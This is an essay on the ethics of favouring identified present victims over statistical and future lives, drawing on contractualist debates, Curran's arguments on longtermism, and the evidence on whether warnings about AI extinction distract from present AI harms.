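Philosophers call the trapped miner an *identified* life. The two people the safety measure would save are *statistical* lives, because nobody can say in advance who they will be. The public and policymakers tend to favor identified people, according to Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. Health officials faced this choice over HIV, when treatment for people who already had AIDS competed for money with prevention that could save more lives. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that because all lives have equal worth, there is no moral basis for putting the patients first. Frick challenges that argument in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*.

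Suppose the mine has lost its register, so the rescuers know that one of its 101 workers is trapped but not which one. He is just as certain to die as before, and few people would think the missing register weakens his claim to be rescued. The rescuers may care more if they know his name, but it is hard to see why that should change what they owe him.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, instead asks whether a particular person is certain to be harmed, even if nobody knows who. In a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a government can stop a deadly comet either by a method that would make a named man in Florida lose his leg or by one that would spread dust over 40 million Californians. The dust would kill the one Californian who has a certain gene, and nobody knows who that is. Steuwer thinks the government should protect the Californian, who would be certain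 to die if the dust were spread. In a second case, a giant roulette wheel would choose the victim at random. No particular person would then face certain death, and Steuwer would allow the government to spread the dust. Otsuka would protect the Californians in both cases.

Most of the people whom health charities save cannot be identified in advance and were not certain to die without help. It takes roughly 900 mosquito nets to save one life, and nobody can say which child would have died. A preference for helping identified people is therefore a reason to treat a sick child before buying nets, but not a reason to buy nets before preparing for a pandemic.

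### How much certainty should count

Certainty of harm is a better reason than identity for favoring people being harmed now, but certainty comes in degrees. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, points out that no real conduct is certain to harm anyone, since even a gun held to someone's head might misfire. Rescues can fail too, so the trapped miner's advantage is that help would raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to almost 100%, while the safety measure would raise each colleague's chance from 97% to 99%.

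Stefánsson argues that survival chances are like pairs of shoes. A first pair is worth far more to someone than an eleventh, and an extra percentage point likewise matters more for a person who is likely to die than for one who is nearly safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Rescuing the trapped miner then adds 1 unit. The safety measure, which raises each colleague's chance from 97% to 99%, adds about 0.0101 per person, or 1.01 for all 100. The two options almost tie, although the safety measure saves twice as many lives on average.

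In Stefánsson's version, the safety measure saves slightly less than one life on average, so this extra weight is enough to justify the rescue. But if 1,000 people worked in the mine, the safety measure would outweigh the rescue by about ten to one. In the wider dispute, if a hospital could save dying patients as cheaply as the best charities save lives, the square-root rule would double the risk reduction a $1 billion program needs to break even, from about 0.003 percentage points to 0.006. A very effective program could still achieve that.

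### Adding up small claims

Frick's own argument is about the size of each person's claim. It comes from *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. People can object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual complaint outweighs any number of weaker ones.

Rüger shows the appeal of this with another choice at the mine. The money could rescue the trapped miner or buy a lifetime's supply of aspirin for workers who get headaches from the stuffy air. Most people would choose the rescue, no matter how many workers had headaches. C. S. Lewis gave a reason for this when he argued that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. Likewise, no worker with a headache suffers anything as bad as death, however many others have one too.

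Some philosophers accept *partial aggregation*, the view that claims of similar seriousness add up, but trivial claims, however many, never outweigh grave ones. They would save ten people from losing the use of their arms and legs before saving one person from death, because the two harms are close enough in seriousness to compare.

A small risk of death could count as trivial, like a headache, or as grave, because the person may die. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses a similar problem in public health, where saving the greatest number of people can conflict with saving those most at risk.

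### Judging beforehand or afterwards

Frick judges each claim by the risk a person faces before anyone acts, an approach called *ex ante*. Rescue would raise the trapped miner's chance of survival by nearly 100 percentage points, and the safety measure would raise each colleague's by 2 points. If we compare the claims one at a time, the trapped miner's is by far the strongest.

On the *ex post* approach, we judge a choice by its possible outcomes. If the mine stays unsafe, some of the 100 will probably die avoidable deaths, and each of them will lose as much as the trapped miner would. Frick thinks anyone who judges this way must choose the safety measure, because two deaths are worse than one.

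Rüger replies that two deaths are only the average. If accidents strike the miners independently, there is about a 60% chance that the safety measure saves at least two people and a 13% chance that it saves nobody. Someone who judges by outcomes could weigh those odds and might still choose the rescue.

Rüger's main objection is that, under Frick's approach, the right choice depends on how much the rescuers know. If the register is lost, each of the 101 workers has a 1 in 101 chance of being the trapped one. A rescue would raise each worker's chance of survival by about 1 percentage point, and the safety measure would raise it by about 2. Each worker would prefer the safety measure, so under Frick's approach the rescuers should choose it. If someone then found the register, they should choose the rescue instead.

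Rüger makes the same point with 26 hostages. A villain will either kill one of them or slightly but permanently disfigure the other 25. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If everyone knows which hostage would die, Frick's approach is to save that hostage. If nobody knows, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if the villain disfigures the rest, so Frick's approach is to let one die. That sacrifices a life to prevent 25 minor injuries, which is the kind of trade contractualists set out to prevent.

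Frick also concedes that the approach goes too far when enough other people are at risk. With 1,000 other miners, the safety measure would save 20 lives on average, and at some number like this Frick would leave the trapped miner to die. To justify this, Frick adds a separate principle about people's overall well-being. Rüger doubts that contractualism is worth much if its supporters can turn to another theory whenever they dislike its conclusions. Fried concludes more generally that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms under a different name. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

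### Curran on disasters that strike everyone together

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that judging by outcomes does not much help those who want to prevent catastrophes, though it may seem to because it counts the deaths that a small risk may cause. Curran imagines a philanthropist who can pay either to treat ten dying patients or to fund research on AI safety. The research would lower a country's risk of an AI disaster from 10 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million. The disaster would kill all 100 million inhabitants, so the research would save 50 lives on average.

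Before the outcome is known, the research gives each inhabitant a 1 in 2 million better chance of survival, which is a very weak claim beside that of a dying patient. Judged by its possible outcomes, the research will either save 100 million people or, with a probability of 99.99995%, save nobody. It cannot save the expected 50. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims, each reduced to one two-millionth of its full strength, and concludes that the philanthropist should treat the patients.

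The mine shows why it matters that everyone would die together. Suppose a single roof has a 3% chance of falling on all 100 workers, and the safety measure cuts that to 1%. The measure still saves two lives on average, but it has a 98% chance of saving nobody. If each worker instead faced a separate risk of the same size, the measure would have an 87% chance of saving at least one person and a 60% chance of saving at least two. Someone could treat these chances as two claims at 87% and 60% of full strength, which is close to a method Steuwer sets out.

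| Way of judging | Accidents strike miners separately | One roof falls on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved on average | Safety measure, 2 to 1 | Safety measure, 2 to 1 |
| Risk beforehand, one person at a time | Rescue, 100 points against 2 | Rescue, 100 points against 2 |
| Outcome afterwards, adding only claims of similar strength | Safety measure, since 87% and 60% together exceed 100% | Rescue, since each claim has only 2% of full strength |

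The last row depends on allowing claims to be added together to some extent. A strict contractualist who judged by outcomes would choose the rescue in both columns, because no single claim for the safety measure reaches 100%.

Curran also argues that a tiny risk of death is too weak a claim for many such claims together to outweigh a near-certain death. A man who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road ought to cross, even though a car might kill him. Curran reasons that if the small risk to himself cannot excuse him from saving the child, then a great many such risks should not outweigh a life either.

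One objection is that some catastrophes are quite likely. Curran answers that, as with the break-even rule, only the reduction in risk counts. Another objection is that Curran discounts the claims for their low probability too early. Someone could first decide that death from AI is as serious as death from illness, then add the claims together, and only then discount them. Curran replies that this order would forbid a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because the passengers' convenience could never count against that person's death, however unlikely a crash was.

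Curran's conclusion depends on how small the reduction in risk is, and many real proposals would reduce it by more than 1 in 2 million. The government package that Shulman and Thornley recommend would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800, if their estimate is right. Mosquito nets prevent about one death for every 900 nets, so the expected benefit of one net is only about twice as large. If we compare claims by each person's risk beforehand, these two are fairly close. The $1 billion AI program in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 100,000, so each person's claim to it is about a hundred times weaker than a claim to a net. If we compare outcomes instead, the case for nets is much stronger than the case for either proposal, because a large shipment of nets is almost certain to save somebody.

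### The volcano problem

The same reasoning counts against much ordinary public safety work. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. An engineering project could protect them, or the money could treat one dying patient, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people think a government should fund it. But each resident's claim is tiny, and either all of them would die or none would, so contractualism seems to favor Donald.

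One of the two solutions Curran offers is to judge a whole program instead of a single project. One project will almost certainly save nobody, but if a government ran 10,000 similar projects against separate hazards, there would be a better than 99% chance that at least one saved a city. Curran thinks attempts to prevent global catastrophes are so unlikely to work that no realistic number of them would reach such odds.

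Curran admits that a useless project could then gain approval by joining a successful program. Approval would depend on how officials grouped their projects, which is also a problem for rules that ignore chances below a threshold.

The other response is to ask why the chance of saving anyone is low. Engineers know how to make buildings that withstand earthquakes, and sooner or later an earthquake will come. Nobody has similar confidence in plans to shape the distant future. This distinction is sensible, but it concerns whether the work will succeed, not whether present victims have a stronger claim. It would also make the asteroid search more like the volcano project than like AI safety, at least if engineers could reliably deflect the asteroids astronomers found.

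Curran accepts that readers may take all this as evidence against contractualism rather than against work on the far future. Curran finds it hard to give up either the conviction that many small harms cannot outweigh a death or the belief that people may guard against catastrophes, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently include both.

### Who owes a remedy

Responsibility differs from the other reasons because it creates a duty to the people harmed. If the mine's owner ignored warnings about the roof, the owner owes the trapped miner a rescue and cannot meet that duty by making another mine safer, even if doing so would save more people. Likewise, an agency that kept someone in prison because of a biased parole formula owes that person a remedy, even if it could do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

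This is a strong reason, but it applies only to whoever caused the harm. A charity that had nothing to do with the collapse has no such duty to the trapped miner, and it can still ask where its money would save the most lives. Responsibility can also be a reason to prevent future harm. If the owner's blasting has weakened the roof over the other 100 workers, the owner owes them a safer mine too. Companies that create a risk of catastrophe have a similar duty to the people they endanger.

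A duty to repair harm is hard to justify if people's claims are judged only by the risk they faced beforehand. Two workers who ran the same risk had equal complaints at the time, even if a rock later crushed only one of them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's kind of contractualism therefore cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation.

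Compensation also requires someone to receive it. A mine owner can pay a dead miner's family, but nobody would be left to pay after human extinction, so the only way to meet the duty in that case is to prevent the extinction.

### Who is worst off

Many ethicists believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who has less. If Ann's welfare is 50 and Bob's is 40, then on this view giving Bob 10 points does more good than giving them to Ann would. This differs from giving priority to people in danger. If the trapped man were the mine's wealthy owner, he would be in as much danger as a worker in his place, but he would already have had a better life than most workers.

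Concern for the worst off is a good reason to help families who cannot afford a $6 net before making Americans slightly safer. It is a weaker reason to help those families before preventing a global catastrophe, because they would be among the victims, and the survivors might be worse off than almost anyone alive today. Curran grants that future people's claims may deserve extra weight if those people are likely to be very badly off.

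### People who may never exist

The other 100 miners are already alive, but suppose the safety measure would instead protect people working in the mine in 2150. Even small choices eventually change who is born, so a miner who dies in 2150 because the owner chose the rescue might never have existed if the owner had chosen safety. If her life was worth living, it is hard to say that choosing the rescue made her worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

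If humanity dies out this century, the people who would have lived in 2150 will never exist, so none of them can complain about having missed a good life. A theory based on individual complaints may therefore give no weight to the trillions of future lives that some estimates include. This is not pure time preference, because it does not depend on when those people would have lived.

Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If this meant that they had no claims, governments would have little duty to them to cut emissions, which Greaves and MacAskill think is clearly wrong.

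The reply works for disasters that leave people alive to suffer, but it is less effective for extinction. Someone can believe that people today should leave a livable planet to future generations without believing that they must ensure those generations exist. Shulman and Thornley note that many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.

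Curran's argument does not depend on this dispute. Curran assumes that future people have the same kinds of claims as anyone else, but still concludes that those claims are too weak because each person would gain so little.

### Future disasters and people alive today

A disaster in the next few decades would also kill people who are alive now, whose complaints count under any theory. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The figure depends on Ord's estimates, which may be too high, but even a much lower risk would still be a danger to living people.

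Most of the people a pandemic in 2040 would kill are already alive, and some of them are the same children who need malaria nets this year. Choosing between malaria and the pandemic is therefore not a choice between present people and future people. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, most of the benefit of prevention goes to people now living. One group is already suffering and the other is only at risk, so critics have to argue from certainty, the size of each claim, or need, and not from whether the victims exist.

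### When the stakes are very high

Greaves and MacAskill think that concern for individual claims has to give way when enough is at stake. Their argument allows for *prerogatives*, permissions to favor one's own interests or those of people one is close to, and for *side-constraints*, prohibitions on acts such as torture.

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies and the prerogatives involved are fairly minor, people ought to choose one of the best options.
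2. The most important decisions today, such as how to spend charitable money, are like this.
3. So people ought to choose one of the best options in those decisions. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately that these are the options that do most for the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill model the first step of their argument on war. In peacetime, people are free to buy luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious danger. In a war for national survival, they may have to give up luxuries, leave their families and face serious danger. But Greaves and MacAskill accept that a parent may always be free to save their own child, and they deny that a better distant future would have justified the guillotine in the French Revolution.

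They answer Frick and other opponents of aggregation with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier makes almost no difference to any other particular person, but they think the Briton may still have a duty to fight. They say much the same about voting and joining an important protest. They concede that none of these examples involves leaving many identified people to die, which is what a donor might do by choosing the far future over patients who need treatment.

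Frick's concession about the larger mine supports Greaves and MacAskill. If 20 statistical lives can outweigh one identified life, the dispute is about how many it takes. $100 for AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as $100 for mosquito nets on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the future population. Someone who would leave the miner trapped to save 20 statistical lives needs a further reason to choose nets when the alternative does 4,000 times as much good.

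Another reason is that most of those 4,000 lives belong to people who may never exist. If we count only people alive now, the same cautious estimate implies that spending on AI safety would save fewer lives than giving the same money to the best charities, so the stakes are not higher and cannot outweigh anyone's claim. On more optimistic guesses about what the spending achieves, it would save more living people than the charities would, and the argument from high stakes would have force even without counting possible people. The argument is therefore strongest for those who count possible people or think the danger is both large and fairly easy to reduce.

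### What the living would have to give up

Shulman and Thornley warn that the value of future generations could justify extreme sacrifices today, and they describe what a government might do if it took that argument seriously. It could pay researchers large salaries to abandon any technology that posed even a slight danger. It could build underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new cures.

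Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would remove a government that tried this, and that imposing it on them would be wrong in any case. Voters' resistance is a good reason not to base public policy on the moral argument, though it does not prove the argument mistaken, since majorities have often neglected people who could not vote.

Greaves and MacAskill answer the general worry that their view demands too much by saying that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, but rich societies are nowhere near it. This is a fair defense of spending more than governments do now, but it leaves the limit unspecified. The argument from high stakes cannot be used to set one, because the stakes remain enormous however much people have already given up.

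Shulman and Thornley's own policy limits government spending on preventing catastrophe to what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety, plus whatever they choose to give for future generations. They expect this to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much as the extreme policy would, because governments have left so many worthwhile precautions unfunded.

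## Whether concern for one kind of risk takes from the other

The distraction argument is a causal claim, so researchers can test it, and the results may differ for attention, money and policy. For example, newspapers can print more stories about extinction without charities losing donors, and even if charities do lose donors, laws may stay the same.

Economists call tea and coffee *substitutes* because someone who drinks more of one usually wants less of the other. They call printers and ink *complements* because someone who buys a printer needs more ink. Two concerns can also be substitutes, complements, or neither. The distraction argument relies on the assumption that concern for future catastrophe and concern for present harm are substitutes.

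### "Instead of nuclear war"

The day after he replied to Acemoglu, Scott Alexander proposed a test of that assumption in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He asked why nobody makes arguments like these:

- Instead of worrying about nuclear war, people should worry about today's smaller wars, such as the one in Ethiopia.
- Instead of preparing for pandemics, people should worry about patients dying of pneumonia now.
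- Instead of worrying about police brutality, people should worry about police who fake evidence.
- Instead of worrying about obstruction in Congress, people should worry about new COVID-19 variants in poor countries.

The two police problems are probably complements, since people who hear about one kind of abuse become more willing to believe in the other. Congress and COVID-19 are almost unrelated, and compete for newspaper space only as any two topics do. The examples about war and disease are closest to the AI dispute, because each pairs a large, speculative danger with a smaller, obvious one. Alexander had never heard anyone argue that concern for one distracts from the other in those cases either, and joked that near-term and long-term AI risk must be the only two concerns that substitute for each other.

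The test can miss real competition between causes, because people may keep quiet about it. Alexander himself suggests that causes have a gentleman's agreement not to attack each other. The agreement fails when critics think the other cause is worthless, and in 2021 many commentators thought that about long-term AI risk. He also recalls an article that treated two causes as competitors, urging funders to spend less on curing disabilities and more on supporting disabled people. Still, most pairs of concerns coexist without complaint, so anyone who calls one a distraction from another should explain why those two compete.

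### What headlines about extinction do to opinion

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern about one kind of AI risk reduces concern about the other in individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second instead judged how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third answered all three questions.

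The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

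Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which the table also uses. The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly misses that standard. It did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger. The figures reported for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

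*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the website LessWrong, goes further and says that the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. Only the first experiment supports that with any confidence. A reader pointed out that the result does not show whether attention to present harms reduces concern about extinction.

A survey experiment also has limits as a test of the distraction argument. Participants read a few headlines and answered at once, while the public has read such headlines for years. Participants could rate every danger highly, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. The researchers also asked about bias and job losses, subjects that critics fear nobody will raise in real life.

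Warnings of extinction may not move people to act, even if they do not distract them from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises more readily when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

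### What the pandemic did to worry about the climate

The idea behind the distraction argument is what psychologists call the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so a new fear pushes out old ones. COVID-19 was an unusually good test of this hypothesis, because a frightening new threat arrived within weeks while climate change stayed as serious as before.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An earlier summary of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 took up more of the news, climate change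 and terrorism took up less, while unemployment and the economy took up more. The pandemic therefore drew attention away from unrelated problems and toward problems it was making worse. Present and future harms from AI involve the same technology, so attention to one may increase attention to the other, as happened with the pandemic and unemployment.

British evidence shows the same split between attention and worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. During a national lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

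On Twitter, however, the share of British posts containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Posts containing "covid" made up 1.5% of the total, nearly twenty times the size of that drop, so most of the attention to the pandemic must have come from other subjects.

Americans and Canadians were willing to address COVID-19 and climate change together. In *The politics of intersecting crises*, Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022) showed 1,695 Americans and 1,058 Canadians pairs of imaginary COVID-19 relief packages with randomly varied contents. They used the answers to predict support for a package with no climate measures and for one costing six times as much, which included clean energy and required companies to cut pollution in return for aid. On a 100-point scale, predicted support was higher for the second package, rising from 66 to 78 in the United States and from 61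 to 75 in Canada. Part of the increase may reflect general support for public works, because the cheaper package contained none. In the American survey, including roads and bridges raised a package's popularity almost as much as including clean energy.

The same researchers also surveyed a panel of Canadians before the pandemic and again in May 2020. People in places with more infections did not lose interest in climate change. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in half of those places fewer than about 0.04% of people had caught the disease by then, and everyone in the country was hearing the same news.

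In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues found that people across 28 European countries who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more worried about the climate. One fear may have increased the other, or some people may be more anxious about everything. In the second case, neither fear would need to increase the other. But average worry about the climate also rose slightly between 2020 and 2021, which we would not expect if people had a small, fixed capacity for worry.

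Studies of social media, however, suggest that concern about one risk can reduce concern about another. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the yearly total fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had gained users. The tweets also expressed less fear and anger. A follow-up with nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found that the effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

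The drop was steeper among American Facebook users. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) counted every link they shared. Links about climate change fell from 0.25% of the daily total to 0.05% in the spring of 2020, then recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

These results fit the surveys if people kept worrying about the climate but posted about something else. That makes the fall in fear and anger harder to explain, though the most worried users may have been the ones who stopped posting about the climate. Spisak and colleagues argue for trusting behavior over surveys because people may tell an interviewer they care about the climate to sound good, but sharing links doesn't measure worry either.

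The war in Ukraine provided a second test, with mixed results. D'Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca (2025), in *The impact of Ukraine's war outbreak on green preferences in Europe*, compared people in nine countries who answered a survey shortly before Russia's invasion in February 2022 with people who answered it shortly after. Worry about climate change was about a tenth of a standard deviation lower afterward, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People also felt less close to green parties, partly because energy prices had risen. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* compared surveys of 27,000 people across the European Union from January and autumn 2022, and found that fear of climate change had risen in 19 of the 27 countries. Both findings could be right if the war reduced worry for a few months and something else, such as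 that summer's heat, later raised it.

In all these studies, a present emergency competed with a slower danger. The distraction argument claims the reverse, that talk of a distant danger pushes out concern for present harm. COVID-19 closed schools and filled hospitals, yet it barely reduced people's worry about the climate. Warnings about AI change nobody's daily life, so they seem unlikely to do more to reduce worry about harms people can already see. But they could still draw attention away from those harms without making anyone worry less about them. When COVID-19 arrived, the share of British tweets and of American Facebook links about the climate fell by more than half, even though people told interviewers they cared about it as much as before.

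### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument about AI in a form that makes it easier to check.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves;
   - it lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks;
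   - it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think it more likely that the success of ChatGPT led to both the investment and the fear of catastrophe than that the fear led to the investment. Some of the money could also pay for work on present problems.

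Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but so are academics and campaigners, many of whom signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence on policy, which they gained by playing risks down.

Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically false pictures, which suggests that present harms worry companies too. In the same year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. If true, this suggests that the company was not trying to advertise its dangers.

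In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, developers might put effort into removing biased text from training data, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

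Their case against the first premise is convincing as far as it goes, but a critic needs only one of the four effects, if it is large. Their examples show that politicians and companies dealt with some present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's later record has the same limitation. In autumn 2025 he signed one law on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models and another on companion chatbots. The legislature found time for both, but nobody knows what it would have done with the time it spent on the first.

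### Who sets the agenda

The best reply to Swoboda and colleagues drops the claim about public opinion and focuses on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. The public could stay worried about bias while the officials who might act on it focus on something else.

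The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 is a likely example of concern about catastrophe drawing attention from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects linked to catastrophe, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find the summit's focus natural, since climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. That is a fair defense of one meeting, but it applies more generally only if the bodies that deal with present harms have comparable money and influence.

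Officials who learn about AI mainly from companies may also adopt the companies' view of which dangers matter. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of talk about extinction, complained in Scientific American in 2023 that too much of the research behind AI policy comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding. This is a good reason to fund independent research, and it applies equally to catastrophic risks, because companies have reasons to understate those too.

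*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself. He no longer believes it, either about individuals or about the coalitions that influence policy. Since Biden's executive order, he says, people working on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, although the two groups are generally unwilling to cooperate.

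The essay suggests that campaigns about AI ethics may now be hurting efforts to prevent extinction, rather than the reverse. Its author thinks the Trump administration disliked these campaigns so much that it came to distrust the word "safety," which made officials less willing to hear about extinction. If so, the two causes share a reputation as well as an audience, and either can suffer when the other becomes unpopular.

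To test directly whether the warnings of 2023 distracted institutions from present harms, researchers would count the staff, hearings and enforcement cases that regulators devoted to those harms before and after the warnings. They would also have to compare places where the warnings influenced officials with places where they did not. Without such a comparison, the claim of distraction is plausible but unproven.

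### Money

Alexander points out that funding one cause takes money from the other only if the donor would otherwise have given it to the other. In 2021, money for long-term AI safety came from sources such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund, which exists to protect the distant future. If the fund gave up on AI, it would probably fund work on preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and neither it nor Musk was likely to pay for work on algorithmic bias.

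On this view, Acemoglu would have had more success asking people who already fund work on unemployment to spend more of that money on jobs lost to AI, because causes compete most for money when the same donor cares about both.

Funding in 2023 is consistent with this. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large supporter of work on present harms, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew.

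This evidence is limited and covers a short period. Foundations take months to arrange a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings attracted attention. Interest in all AI topics was also rising after ChatGPT appeared, which could have hidden a loss to any one of them. Still, the figures make an immediate collapse in support for present causes very unlikely.

Alexander's point has an important exception in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them care about both malaria and extinction. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded both GiveWell's recommended charities and work on AI and pandemics, so a larger grant to one can mean a smaller grant to the other. Careers involve the same choice. In 2025 the career advice organization 80,000 Hours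 decided to focus its new effort on helping people work on advanced AI, and some of those people might otherwise have gone into global health.

Even when the two causes compete for donations, both can receive more if total giving grows. GiveWell expects its grants to more than double between 2025 and 2026, a period when warnings about AI were louder than ever. It might have raised still more without those warnings, but if fear of AI is diverting money from malaria, it has not diverted enough to prevent this expected growth.

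### Measures that serve both aims

Some policies reduce both present harm and future risk. Cutting emissions, for example, also makes the air cleaner. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths worldwide, and people who live near a power plant benefit as soon as it closes.

Disease surveillance also helps with both kinds of risk. In 2022 wastewater tests found poliovirus in London and New York, and health officials responded with vaccination campaigns. A network that looks for polio and influenza every week can also give early warning of an engineered disease, and the regular practice makes its staff better prepared for one.

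A program that also saves lives from ordinary harms can match the alternative with a smaller reduction in catastrophic risk. Suppose a $1 billion surveillance program would save 100,000 people from ordinary outbreaks, while a charity could save 250,000 with the same money. To match the charity, the program would need to prevent another 150,000 expected deaths by making a global catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the program would have to lower its probability by about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.003 if it did nothing about ordinary outbreaks.

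For AI, present harms could make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that systems already in use may worsen other existential risks without escaping human control. A country where false medical claims are widespread, for instance, might respond badly to a pandemic. If so, reducing misinformation would protect people both now and later. The paper describes itself as a first step and does not estimate the size of the effect. It gives a reason to expect some overlap between reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe, but not to treat all work on present harms as protection against extinction.

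Testing rules are probably the clearest overlap in AI policy. If the law lets independent auditors examine a powerful model before its release, they can check both whether it discriminates against job applicants and whether it would help someone make a weapon.

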